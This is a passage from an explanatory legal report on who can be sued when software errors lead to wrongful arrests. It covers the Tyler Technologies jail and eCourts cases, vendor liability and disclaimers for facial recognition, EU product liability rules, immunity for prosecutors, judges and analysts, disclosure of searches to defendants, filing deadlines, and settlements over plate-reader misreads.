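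The plaintiffs sued the county under Section 1983 and sued Tyler for ordinary negligence under Tennessee law. They asked for about $2,000 for each hour of unlawful detention, or $144 million in all. Tyler answered that it had not caused the detentions because its contract made other companies responsible for the jail's software and for connecting the systems.

In October 2018, Judge Samuel Mays allowed the negligence claim against Tyler to proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that the jail would not have held anyone too long if Tyler had designed and connected its software properly. Mays also thought the harm was foreseeable, because a company hired to track criminal defendants should expect careless work to keep some of them in jail. A federal judge in Texas had reasoned the same way in 2008 about a contractor in Dallas County.

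Tyler also invoked a rule that bars people who have no contract with the defendant from suing for negligence over purely financial losses. Mays rejected that defense because losing one's liberty is more than a financial loss. But he dismissed a separate claim that Tyler had trained staff badly, because the plaintiffs had not identified any badly trained employee or explained how that person's mistakes had injured them.

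The case settled for $4.9 million, and Mays approved the agreement in December 2021. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, about 3,500 people may have been held too long. The defendants, including Tyler and five other companies, denied any wrongdoing.

The amount Tyler paid is not public. Dries reported in *County Commission approves $2.45M settlement in jail tracking glitch lawsuit* that the county approved paying exactly half the total, so the six companies and their insurers together paid at most $2.45 million. Even if Tyler had paid all of that, it would have been about 0.15% of its roughly $1.6 billion in revenue that year.

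The detainees got less than the headline figure suggests. Their lawyers received $2.4 million after five years of work, and eight lead plaintiffs shared another $140,000:

$4,900,000 − $2,400,000 − $140,000 = $2,360,000

Divided equally among 3,500 people, that would be about $670 each before administrative costs. But payments depended on the length of the detention, and some people who were held only briefly got nothing. Many others never applied. Six weeks before the deadline, the administrator had received 72 claims, worth about $1,800 each if all were valid.

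The agreement required the county to review complaints from people who said they should have been released, normally within 72 hours. For a year, the county had to circulate lists meant to identify anyone the courts had overlooked. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee imposed no comparable duty on Tyler to test or repair its software. The companies and the county gave up any claims against each other, so no later suit between them will determine which was mostly to blame.

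### Old warrants in North Carolina

Kevin Spruill of Raleigh says officers arrested him three times in 2023 on the same warrant, which officers had already served. The warrant was still listed in eCourts, the state's new electronic court system, and he spent hours each time convincing officers that the system was wrong, according to *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems* (Hewlett, 2026). Tyler built eCourts under a ten-year, $100 million contract.

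Two people sued in May 2023, and others joined them. Timia Chaplin, one of the first plaintiffs, said that a glitch led to her arrest on charges a court had dismissed nearly a month earlier, according to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet. The plaintiffs alleged that several dozen people in Mecklenburg County spent extra time in jail during the first days of the rollout, Insurance Journal reported. Their complaint also listed problems with Tyler systems in four other states between 2011 and 2022, according to WFAE (2023), a public radio station in Charlotte. Those earlier problems made it harder for Tyler to argue that the new ones were unforeseeable.

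In spring 2025, Judge William Osteen refused to dismiss the negligence claim against Tyler. Carolina Journal's *Judge allows eCourts lawsuit to proceed against vendor, Mecklenburg sheriff* quotes his warning that his findings about the company's duty were "preliminary". The court would have to decide at a later stage whether Tyler owed the plaintiffs any duty.

By then most of the public officials were out of the case. The plaintiffs had agreed to drop two state court administrators, several clerks and one sheriff. Osteen released another sheriff, who had immunity under state law for carelessness in carrying out warrants. A lawyer for the state had argued that jailing someone on a warrant that looks valid does not by itself violate the Constitution, even if the warrant has been recalled. If she was right, the software company may be the only remaining defendant that had a duty to check the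 record and has no immunity.

Tyler told the court that the system "works as designed" and that, as only a vendor, it was not responsible for how others used its product (Sawicki, 2025, *Tyler Tech Says NC Digital Court System 'Works As Designed'*). It did not have to prove this to a jury before a settlement, subject to a judge's approval, appeared on the docket in September 2026 (Hewlett, 2026, *The eCourts Legal Saga May Be Over*). Tyler agreed to set up a fund for people whom officers had wrongly arrested or detained, and hundreds may receive payments. The company admitted nothing and says the claims have no merit.

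### Who makes the decision

An officer who finds an active warrant in the court's records has little to decide. Judges expect officers to carry out warrants, and people under arrest often say there has been a mistake, so the software's error leads almost directly to someone being jailed.

A detective with a candidate list still has to choose a face, look for other evidence and ask a judge for a warrant. The list may also be accurate even when it includes an innocent person, because it shows only that two faces look alike, whereas the record of an active warrant in Spruill's case was false. A facial recognition company that says its product worked as designed therefore has a much better argument than Tyler did.

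A superseding cause is a later decision that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, and a detective's decision to skip every check could well qualify. But the defense generally fails if the risk of that decision is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If a company sells police a system knowing that many departments use it without corroboration, it should expect arrests on uncorroborated matches. This argument against the company has grown stronger since 2019, because every publicized wrongful arrest makes the next one easier to foresee.

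Even a plaintiff who wins on causation may collect very little. Here is an example with invented numbers. A jury puts the harm at $300,000 and assigns 90% of the fault to the detective and 10% to the vendor. Many states make each defendant pay only its own share:

0.10 × $300,000 = $30,000

Other states let a plaintiff collect the whole amount from one defendant in at least some cases, so the vendor could owe all $300,000 if the detective turned out to be immune. Where the vendor owes only its own share, a lawyer could easily spend more than the $30,000 at stake on hiring a software expert and fighting over trade secrets. That expense may deter suits against vendors more than any legal doctrine does.

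### Is a vendor part of the government?

Selling to the police does not give a company the state authority that Section 1983 requires. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not acting for the state when it fired employees, even though nearly all its money came from public sources. A vendor with a police contract has a weaker connection to an arrest than the school had to the firings.

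The best precedent for treating a vendor as acting for the state is *West v. Atkins* (1988). The Supreme Court held that a private doctor treating prisoners under contract acted for the state, because the state had given him its own duty to provide medical care. A vendor whose employees ran the search and picked the suspect would look more like that doctor, but most vendors license a tool and leave those tasks to police. A vendor that did pick suspects might also be denied qualified immunity, as a private prison company's guards were in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997).

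The Tyler plaintiffs showed that a person can sue a private company for negligence whether or not it acted for the state, and without having to identify a constitutional right or an earlier case like his own.

### What a disclaimer is worth

Clearview AI and other vendors warn users, in contracts or on result pages, that a match is only a lead. In court, the company can argue that it warned the officer not to rely on the match alone.

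The person in jail never signed the contract, so its terms cannot waive his claims. A city's promise to cover the vendor's losses may decide which of them ultimately pays, but it does not prevent him from suing. Tyler relied heavily on its contract in Shelby County, but Mays considered only whether the contract clearly contradicted the plaintiffs' account of what Tyler had done, and found that it didn't.

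A disclaimer is also evidence that the vendor foresaw the mistake. That would not matter much if warnings worked, but The Washington Post found that police have often ignored much the same warning in their own departments' written policies. Under the approach many states follow, a warning does not excuse a dangerous design if the maker could reasonably have built a safer one. A plaintiff's best argument would be that the company knew officers ignored the disclaimer and kept relying on it anyway.

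### Is software a product, and was it defective?

A company that sells a defective product can be liable to an injured person without proof that it was careless. Courts developed that rule for physical goods, and they disagree about whether it covers software.

The closest precedent on a criminal justice tool favors vendors. After a man released before trial in New Jersey allegedly killed her son, June Rodgers sued over the risk assessment that the state's judges consult when deciding whom to release. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that the assessment was not a product under New Jersey law, because nobody sold it commercially and because it consisted of information and guidance. Facial recognition companies do sell their software, so only the second reason would help them.

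Other judges have been more willing to treat software as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case about a mushroom guide that led two readers to eat poisonous mushrooms, the Ninth Circuit said the ideas in a book are not a product but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed to do. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go forward against the maker of a chatbot app, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. A face search engine falls somewhere between a book and an app, because its output is information but people complain about how it produces that information.

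A plaintiff who wins this point must still prove that the software was defective. Buyers know that most faces on a candidate list are the wrong ones, so showing that a search returned an innocent man does not prove a defect.

A plaintiff would do better to challenge the design of the software around the face comparison than the comparison itself. A company could refuse images that are too small or show too much of the side of the face. It could return nothing when no score is high enough, stop users from lowering the threshold, or attach to every result the number of other candidates and the quality of the image searched. Detroit's police now record much of this in a report for the magistrate, which suggests that a vendor's software could produce it automatically. The company would reply that stricter settings also miss true matches, and that police asked for the flexibility. A jury would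 have to weigh the extra leads from looser settings against the extra wrongful arrests, and nobody has good data on either.

### Scores that look like probabilities

Police said software had matched Jalil Richardson with "85 percent accuracy", and Robert Dillon was a 93% match. Showing a similarity score as a percentage makes it easy to mistake for the probability that the match is correct. If a vendor chose that format after being told that officers misunderstood it, the choice would be good evidence of carelessness.

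A plaintiff would need to know what the software displayed. In Killinger's case, the officer got the "100%" match figure from casino staff, who may have come up with the number themselves. It is also unclear whether the software produced the figure in the police report that called a result a "100% match". Discovery from the vendor could settle the question, but only if the plaintiff has sued the vendor or obtained a subpoena.

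Suing the company over exaggerated advertising is a promising theory, but misrepresentation claims usually belong to someone who relied on the statement. An arrested person, who did not rely on the advertising himself, would have to argue that police did and that he was the foreseeable victim. Regulators do not face that difficulty. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software had no racial or gender bias. The company agreed to stop making unsupported claims, but the order awarded no money.

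### The European Union's two directives

American courts are divided on whether software is a product, but the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines it as one, whether it runs on the customer's computers or the vendor's. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

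Several of its rules address the defenses described above. A company cannot use a contract or disclaimer to escape liability to an injured person. Instructions and warnings still count in deciding whether the product was defective, but courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. If both a defect and someone else's conduct caused the harm, the company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the other person. Judges can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

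But the directive compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, not for time in jail. According to its preamble, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves create liability either, which leaves little room to interpret the directive as covering lost liberty. Mays's negligence ruling in Tennessee was more generous to detainees in this respect.

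Someone wrongly jailed in Europe could still use the directive if the arrest caused an illness or injury. A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress might be enough, and the claim could then include any resulting lost earnings. A person in the position of Harvey Murphy, who says he was assaulted in jail, would have a qualifying injury but would have to show that a defect in the software caused it. Someone held for a day who recovered quickly would have no claim under the directive, however bad the software was. Both could still sue for negligence under national law.

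In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive to help with that kind of claim. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The directive's withdrawal probably harmed wrongly arrested people less than it seems. The proposal's preamble excluded cases in which a system only gave information or advice and a person then assessed it and acted. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a person in the ordinary way. A detective who chooses a face from a candidate list closely fits that exclusion, so a vendor would have had a strong argument that the directive did not apply to it.

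## Can analysts, prosecutors and judges be sued, and what can the accused find out?

Porcha Woodruff did not sue the investigator who picked her face from the search results, the two colleagues who confirmed the choice, the prosecutor who authorized the warrant or the magistrate who signed it.

Suits against prosecutors and judges are usually dismissed early because both have absolute immunity for their work in court, even if they acted in bad faith. Analysts have only qualified immunity, but they make no sworn statements, so a plaintiff rarely has a false statement to sue over.

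### Prosecutors and judges

In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the Supreme Court barred a suit by a man whose murder conviction had been overturned and who accused the prosecutor of knowingly using false testimony. The justices accepted that immunity would leave some victims of dishonest prosecutors with no remedy, but they feared that the threat of lawsuits would make honest prosecutors timid. They also noted that criminal law and professional discipline could still punish dishonest ones.

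A prosecutor's immunity from lawsuits depends on what the prosecutor was doing. In *Burns v. Reed* (1991), police in Indiana suspected Cathy Burns of shooting her two sons. They questioned her under hypnosis after a prosecutor told them they could, and treated what she said as a confession. The prosecutor also advised them that they probably had probable cause. He then presented the confession at a hearing to get a search warrant, and nobody told the judge about the hypnosis. The Court held that he was absolutely immune for his part in the hearing but not for his advice to the police.

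The same distinction would apply to a facial recognition search. A prosecutor could not be sued for letting a judge believe that a witness had identified the suspect without the software's help, but could be sued for telling a detective that a match and a lineup were enough for an arrest. Qualified immunity would probably still protect the prosecutor who gave that advice while the law on lineups that follow a match remains unsettled.

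Prosecutors also lose absolute immunity if they swear to the facts themselves. In *Kalina v. Fletcher* (1997), a prosecutor in Washington State incorrectly swore that a store employee had identified a burglary suspect from a set of photographs. The Court let the suspect sue because any witness could have sworn to that statement. In Woodruff's case, the detective swore to the facts, and the prosecutor only authorized the request.

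Judges have even broader protection. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilize her 15-year-old daughter. He held no hearing and appointed no lawyer for the girl, who was told she was having her appendix out. The Supreme Court held that he was immune because approving petitions was a judicial act and no law clearly put this one outside his court's power. Signing an arrest warrant is a far more ordinary judicial act, so a magistrate who signs a weak one will not have to pay damages.

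### Arrest teams and analysts

Officers who arrest the person named in a warrant are also generally protected, unless the warrant is plainly defective or they know it rests on a lie. In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), the Supreme Court said that officers asked to help carry out a warrant may assume that whoever requested it gave the magistrate enough information. If that assumption is wrong, the arrest is still unlawful, but the officer who requested the warrant is to blame.

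An analyst's liability is less clear. Choosing one face from 73 may affect the arrest more than anything the prosecutor does, but a wrong choice is usually just a mistake, and people cannot recover damages under Section 1983 for carelessness. An analyst who labels the wrong face an "investigative lead" also has not told the detective anything false.

Michigan negligence law offers a wrongly arrested person little more. A government employee is liable only for gross negligence that was "the proximate cause" of the injury, a phrase the state's courts read as the most immediate and direct cause. An analyst could argue that the witness, the detective or the magistrate, who all acted later, was a more direct cause.

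Dishonest analysts have less protection. In *Gregory v. City of Louisville* (2006), the Sixth Circuit refused to shield from suit a state laboratory examiner accused of fabricating a hair comparison before a man's rape trial. An analyst who invented a score or hid a better match could face a similar claim. But the analyst could not be sued for repeating the falsehood at trial, because witnesses have absolute immunity for their testimony.

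Proving dishonesty requires records, and some analysts keep very few. A Minnesota court order attached to the ACLU's April 2026 brief in the Cleveland murder case describes a software search for a man filmed carrying a television out of a St. Paul clinic during the unrest of May 2020. The software returned 20 booking photographs. The analyst ruled out several people by eye, decided that Gerald Archambault was possibly the man, and did not keep the results. In September 2024, Judge Andrew Gordon found that neither the software nor the process reliably produced accurate results and barred the evidence. He let the burglary case continue because a separate tip had named Archambault.

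If the analyst had been wrong, Archambault could not have shown how close the other 19 faces were. The loss of the results probably would not have given him a separate claim, because under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police who fail to preserve potentially useful evidence violate the Constitution only if they acted in bad faith.

### Do more approvals prevent mistakes?

Defenders of this system can argue that several approvals make a mistake less likely. Suppose that each of four reviewers has an even chance of noticing a wrong name. If they examine the evidence separately, the mistake gets past all four only about 6% of the time:

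0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

But each reviewer usually relies on the one before. If the first compares the photographs and the other three read only her conclusion, they miss the mistake about half the time, about as often as a single reviewer would. In Woodruff's case, the prosecutor and magistrate could not have checked the investigator's unexplained choice.

Under *Messerschmidt*, each additional approval of a warrant request weakens the case against the detective, but the injured person cannot sue the prosecutor or magistrate instead because both are immune. That might be acceptable if the approvals reflected independent checks. Detroit at least makes such checks possible by requiring officers to attach the search report to their requests.

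### The right to know about the search

People cannot sue over a search they never learn about. In principle, the criminal case should reveal it, because *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favorable to the accused that could affect the outcome. Prosecutors and defense lawyers disagree about whether a candidate list counts as such evidence.

Francisco Arteaga's case shows why. In November 2019 a robber pistol-whipped a store employee in West New York, New Jersey, and took $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the surveillance video to a state intelligence center, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York City police. A detective there chose a new still, ran a search and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees, including one who had not seen the robbery itself, then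 picked his photograph from separate lineups.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items about the search. Prosecutors provided two: the matched photograph with its score, and the top ten candidates. The trial judge refused to make them hand over the rest. She reasoned that the New York police were a separate agency, that their search had only supplied a photograph for the lineup, and that the witnesses had provided the probable cause.

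An appeals court reversed the trial judge's ruling in June 2023. In *State v. Arteaga*, Mawla (2023) wrote for the court that the New York unit had joined the prosecution team by running the search at New Jersey's request, so prosecutors had to get the information from the unit. The defense needed the details to challenge the witnesses and the investigation, and to argue that someone else on the list was guilty. The court ordered prosecutors to provide all 11 remaining items, including the software's source code.

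The court still let the witnesses' identifications stay in the case. Mawla wrote that the reason police put someone in a lineup has no bearing on whether the lineup was suggestive. That weakens the argument that a software match taints the lineup built around it. But the court recognized that a lineup based on a mistaken match leaves the witness with "no actual perpetrator to choose", and it let the defense make that point to a jury.

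New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed the ruling in June 2026. Tybear Miles was charged with murder after a shooting in Jersey City that no identified witness saw. An informant, who also had not seen the shooting, recognized a man on video from nearby as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name. Police searched with his profile photograph, and an officer reported "a positive match" for Miles. The four pages that prosecutors handed over seem to come from two searches. Photographs of Miles ranked first through fifth in one search, but he ranked eighth out of ten in the other.

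Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial. Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, rejected that argument for a unanimous court but also rejected automatic disclosure of all 13 items. The ruling treats the information this way:

| Information | What it could show | Must prosecutors disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software's name, maker, version and published error rates | Whether anyone has tested it | Yes |
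| The analyst's name, training, report and notes | Who chose the face, and why | Yes |
| The original photograph and any edited copies | Whether the image was poor or altered | Yes |
| The matching photographs and how the scores work | Whether someone else was a closer match | Yes |
| Source code | Faults in the software itself | Only if the defense shows a particular need |

The compromise seems reasonable. Miles's lawyer told the justices he did not know how helpful the source code would be. An innocent person would usually learn more from the candidate list and the analyst's notes, which are also much easier for prosecutors to provide. Fasciale wrote that this basic information will be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases.

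The accused may have a right to information that no one has. New Jersey's state police found no record of a search for Miles, and the public defender's office told the court it was "very unclear" where the results had come from. The court left the trial judge to decide what should happen if prosecutors cannot produce the rest.

The ruling binds only New Jersey courts and helps only people whose cases reach this stage. Someone whose charges are dropped early may never see the file. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, and in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not disclose, before a defendant agrees to plead guilty, material that would only undermine a witness. *Imbler* bars a suit for damages against a prosecutor who improperly hides a search.

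### How Tolbert's case stands

Qeyeon Tolbert's lawyers found out about the Clearview search before trial. One of them, Brian Fallon, said in News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* that he saw Clearview's disclaimer when prosecutors finally gave him the results. The affidavit for the search warrant had not mentioned the software.

The trial court has excluded the evidence twice. In January 2025, Judge McMonagle threw out everything police found in the apartment, including a pistol, a black Adidas jumpsuit and several phones. To appeal, Ohio prosecutors had to certify that the ruling had destroyed any reasonable possibility of an effective prosecution.

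The appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2025, but only because McMonagle had not explained it fully enough. *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025) required him to make findings on the usual test for false statements in an affidavit and on an Ohio rule about inferences that an officer presents as facts. If such an inference was important and the officer hid it deliberately or with conscious indifference, the warrant fails even if the other evidence was enough.

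The trial court then excluded the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed again. According to the ACLU's brief, the second order treated the warrant application as a court filing, and Clearview's disclaimer says its results may not be used in court filings. Prosecutors disagree. The appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026), so no appeals court has decided whether police had to tell the judge about the search.

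Prosecutors have a serious argument that the search did not matter much. Police had street-camera video of the shooting and of the gunman running toward the building. Six days later, they saw a man with the same build, hair, clothing and walk come out of that area and later go in and out through the front door. According to the detective's report, that door opens directly into Tolbert's apartment.

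But the affidavit did not say where the door led, and the building has several apartments. The ACLU argues that only the supposed identification, which led police to Tolbert's parole address, connected the suspect to Apartment 1. A judge looks only at the affidavit. That rule hurt Woodruff, who wanted to rely on evidence the detective never gathered, but here it hurts the prosecutors because the detective had a useful fact and left it out.

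Excluding evidence gives police a strong incentive to tell judges the truth, since they can lose a murder case by hiding a search they could easily have disclosed. But if Tolbert is guilty, exclusion may let Blake Story's killer go free. It does little directly for an innocent person, because police who search the wrong home usually find nothing to exclude, and a suppression order doesn't award damages.

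### When it is too late to sue

Section 1983 sets no filing deadline, so federal courts use each state's deadline for personal injury suits. Kentucky and Tennessee allow one year, New Jersey and Ohio two, Maryland and Michigan three, and North Dakota six. Plaintiffs may have to act much sooner on state law claims. New Jersey generally requires notice to a public agency within 90 days, and Maryland requires notice to a local government within a year.

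Federal law determines when the time limit for suing starts to run. For an arrest without a warrant, it generally starts when the person first appears before a judge, or on release if that comes sooner. In *Wallace v. Kato* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against a man whom Chicago police had arrested at 15 and who spent more than eight years in custody before prosecutors dropped the case. He sued within a year of the dismissal, but his time to sue over the arrest had run out while he was in custody. The time limit for a malicious prosecution claim starts later, when the criminal case ends in the accused's favor. The later start helps most people in facial recognition cases because police usually arrested them on a warrant, and a challenge to that kind of arrest is generally a malicious prosecution claim.

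Even with the later start, Kimberlee Williams's time ran out in December 2024, sixteen months before her lawyers complained to the police departments.

Williams's time to sue ran while she knew nothing about the software, because courts generally start counting once a person knows that she has been injured and who did it, even if she does not know why. Williams knew in 2021 that Maryland police had jailed her for crimes in a state she had never visited. She could have sued then and learned about the search through discovery, but she would have had to find a lawyer willing to sue three police departments without knowing what had gone wrong.

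Maryland law delays the deadline if the defendant's fraud kept the plaintiff from discovering her claim. Williams could have argued that police committed such fraud by leaving the software out of their application for charges. The police would have answered that the omission hid their method but not the arrest. Williams's argument would have been uncertain at best.

A plaintiff also has to identify the right person in time. In September 2023, seven months after Woodruff's arrest, the detective's lawyers still described the prosecutor who approved the warrant as "presently unidentified". They received the name about a year after the arrest, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The prosecutor was immune, but it can take as long to learn an analyst's name. In the Sixth Circuit, a plaintiff who sues an unknown "John Doe" generally cannot substitute the real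 name after the deadline for suing. Under Kentucky's one-year limit, this rule could protect an analyst whose name appears only in police files.

Under *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), if winning a damages suit would imply that a person's conviction was wrong, that person cannot sue until a court or governor has set the conviction aside. The time limit for suing starts only then.

Detroit's review of old cases covered arrests and warrants up to August 2023. Michigan's three-year limit for suing has run out for most of the people in the review whose charges police or prosecutors dropped, so learning about the search now would rarely help them in court. Someone who pleaded guilty to a crime he did not commit may still have time to sue, but he would first have to get the conviction overturned.

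## Does it differ for plate readers, gunshot sensors and other tools?

People who sue over other police tools mostly name the same defendants, the officer and the city, and rarely the vendor. If anyone pays, it is usually the city. License plate readers differ because an officer can check a plate just by looking at it, so a court is less likely to excuse an officer who didn't.

A plate reader photographs passing cars, turns each plate into text and compares it with a "hot list" of plates that police want to find. If a plate matches, officers get an alert and often stop the car within minutes. They have no warrant, so they cannot rely on a magistrate's approval if the alert is wrong.

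### One misread digit in San Francisco

On the night of March 30, 2009, Denise Green drove her burgundy Lexus past a San Francisco police car with a plate reader. Her plate was 5SOW350, but the reader recorded 5SOW750, the wanted plate of a gray GMC truck. The photograph was too dark and blurry to read, and the two officers in the car already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the number to other units.

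Sergeant Ja Han Kim saw the Lexus, read the first three characters of its plate and called for backup. While he waited, he stopped behind Green at a red light with nothing blocking his view, but he did not read the rest of the plate. He also knew that the wanted plate belonged to a different make and color of vehicle. At least four officers then pointed guns at Green, and Kim handcuffed her while she was on her knees. He ran her full plate number only after officers had searched her and the car. Green said the stop lasted up to 20 minutes.

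Green sued Kim, the police department and the city. A trial judge ruled for the defendants, reasoning that Kim could assume the officers in the camera car had checked the plate, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. Sessions (2014), in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, wrote that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself justify even a brief stop, which requires only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. The city did not dispute that an unconfirmed alert was insufficient.

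San Francisco trained its officers to look at the plate after an alert, then confirm that the number was still wanted. The officers in the camera car had asked the dispatcher to confirm the number, but nobody had looked at the plate. Kim could rely on what his colleagues told him, but they had never told him that they had seen the plate. A jury could also find that the guns and handcuffs had turned the stop into an arrest, which requires probable cause, and Kim had testified that he didn't think he had it.

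The court refused to grant Kim qualified immunity before trial. It relied on *Washington v. Lambert* (1996), which did not involve plate readers. Police in that case had drawn guns on two cooperative robbery suspects and handcuffed them. Green did not need a decision about plate readers because the judges treated her case as an ordinary stop with too little suspicion and too much force. That reasoning matters for facial recognition cases such as Porcha Woodruff's, in which Judge Levy thought the detective would probably be immune because nobody had cited a decision about relying on the technology.

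San Francisco paid $500,000 to settle the lawsuits over her detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019). The newspaper also traced the city's ban on police use of facial recognition to a policy review that began with her case.

### Why it is easier to prove that an officer didn't look

The warrant affidavit protected Woodruff's detective from complaints about checks she had not made. Kim had no affidavit, so the judges could consider everything he knew and could have seen. They held that an officer who gets incomplete information has a continuing duty to ask about it.

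Reading the whole plate also gives a definite answer, because nobody who does so can honestly think that 350 is 750. Photographs are harder to judge, and people can honestly disagree about whether two of them show the same man. The Reno officer, for example, thought Jason Killinger looked "strikingly similar" to a trespasser. Kim admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the whole plate, which also settled whether his failure to check had caused the harm.

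A lawyer in a plate reader case doesn't need to learn how the software works to prove that the officer failed to look at the plate. Video often shows the stop, the plate and the officer's position, and the officer who failed to look is usually the one who made the stop. In a facial recognition case, the analyst who saw the other possible matches may never have spoken to the officer who wrote the affidavit.

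Still, a plaintiff can lose even when the police made a plain mistake. In July 2023, deputies in Richland County, South Carolina, got an alert for a stolen South Carolina plate, VED953, on a white Toyota Camry. Shauna Ashmon's white Camry had the same number, but on an Alaska veteran's plate. One deputy drew his gun, and he and another deputy handcuffed her and her passenger, Genecia Drayton. A sergeant told the deputies they needed to verify plates before making a stop, and they released the women after about five minutes.

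In *Ashmon v. Zalenski*, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina recommended granting the deputies qualified immunity without deciding whether the stop was lawful. Judges there look first to decisions of the Supreme Court, the Fourth Circuit and the state's highest court, so *Green* carries less weight than it would in California. The women had also given up their state law claims and their claims against the sheriff's department, which left only claims that qualified immunity could defeat.

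### What cities have paid for wrongful stops

| Person | What was wrong with the alert | What police did | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise Green, San Francisco, 2009 | One misread digit | Held her at gunpoint in handcuffs | $500,000 |
| Brittney Gilliam and family, Aurora, Colorado, 2020 | Right number, wrong state | Handcuffed her and two girls; held the family for over two hours | $1.9 million |
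| Isoke Robinson, Detroit, 2023 | Same model of car, no matching plate number | Put her young son in a patrol car; kept her car for weeks | $35,000 |
| Brandon Upchurch, Toledo, Ohio, 2024 | One misread digit | Set a police dog on him; jailed him for several hours | $35,000 proposed |

The Aurora error was the same as the one in South Carolina. The family's Colorado plate had the same number as a stolen vehicle's Montana plate, CBS News reported. According to the family's lawsuit, as reported by Atlanta Black Star, the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle, and officers ignored Gilliam's repeated offers to show her registration. *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police* (Slevin, 2024) describes the girls lying face down in a parking lot, crying for their mothers.

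Aurora paid more than twice the combined total of about $910,000 that police agencies paid the four people who settled facial recognition cases, even though nobody in the family went to jail. Several relatives shared the money. Bystanders' video of the stop had also gone viral, and few cities would want a jury to watch it.

Upchurch received much less, despite strong evidence. A reader made by Flock Safety, the leading plate reader company, had wrongly matched his red Dodge pickup to a stolen tan Chevrolet Malibu. Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’* reports that Officer Adrian Wilson read the truck's actual plate number to a dispatcher and went ahead with the stop anyway. Because he had read out the right number, Wilson could not say that he misunderstood the machine. The department reprimanded him for "failing to verify the plate as stolen".

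Toledo's law department nevertheless asked the city council to settle for $35,000, according to *Council hears equipment subscription and grant requests*, a summary of the meeting. An internal investigation had cleared the officers over the dog attack. Police had also charged Upchurch with resisting arrest, which may have lowered the settlement amount even though all the charges were dismissed.

### Searching for a car that looks similar

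Some plate readers can also search by make, model and color when police have no plate number. This has much the same weakness as a face search, because it returns cars that resemble the one police want, and many people own similar cars.

Detroit police went to Isoke Robinson's home after a drive-by shooting because she drove a Dodge Charger, the model witnesses had described. At least ten officers came in five patrol cars, according to Atlanta Black Star's *‘Wouldn’t Stop Crying’* (2025). The safeguards Detroit adopted after Woodruff's arrest and in its settlement with Robert Williams would not have helped her, because they cover only facial recognition.

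San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking in November 2025. A Flock search found one, and police arrested all three people in it. Hugo Parra, a passenger, spent nearly a month in jail, although the suspect had worn a gray hoodie and Parra's was white. The time stamp on the camera record put the car about five miles from the crime, according to Ars Technica's *Man jailed for a month* (2026). Police also had a witness statement, which will probably be central to their defense in the resulting lawsuit.

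Parra still has a better argument than Woodruff did, because the record that police relied on also contained the fact that pointed away from him. He does not have to argue that they should have looked for it. Police made nearly the same mistake in Miami when they ignored the time stamp on a bank's video and arrested Jason Vernau.

The camera companies have mostly not been defendants in these cases. Steven Melvin is suing a sheriff's office in South Carolina over a Flock alert that led a deputy to hold him at gunpoint in 2024, according to WFAE's *York County man held at gunpoint after Flock camera mistake, lawsuit says* (2026). Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground* counted 23 federal suits against Flock, but a suit over surveillance is different from one over a wrong match. In a Georgia case filed in October 2026, for example, Tyler Murkerson alleges that deputies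 used Flock to follow his car for months while he was suing their sheriff, according to Torpey's *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* (2026).

### How an accurate camera produces false alerts

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen cars or cars linked to felonies and found that the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them. TechSpot reported that Flock, the camera company, blamed the city's unusual camera setup. Flock claims that its cameras generally capture 93% of plates accurately, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026).

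Both figures could be true of the same camera. Suppose that 100,000 cars pass it and ten of them have plates on the hot list. At 93% accuracy, the camera reads about nine of those ten correctly. It also misreads about 7,000 other plates. Suppose that one misreading in 300 happens to produce a number on the hot list:

7,000 × 1/300 ≈ 23

Officers would get about 32 alerts, and 23 of them, or roughly 71%, would be wrong. Apart from the 93%, these figures are invented, so they don't explain what happened in Roseville, but they show why a low error rate per car does not justify pointing a gun at the driver. Wanted cars are so rare that misreadings can outnumber them even if only a small share of other cars are misread.

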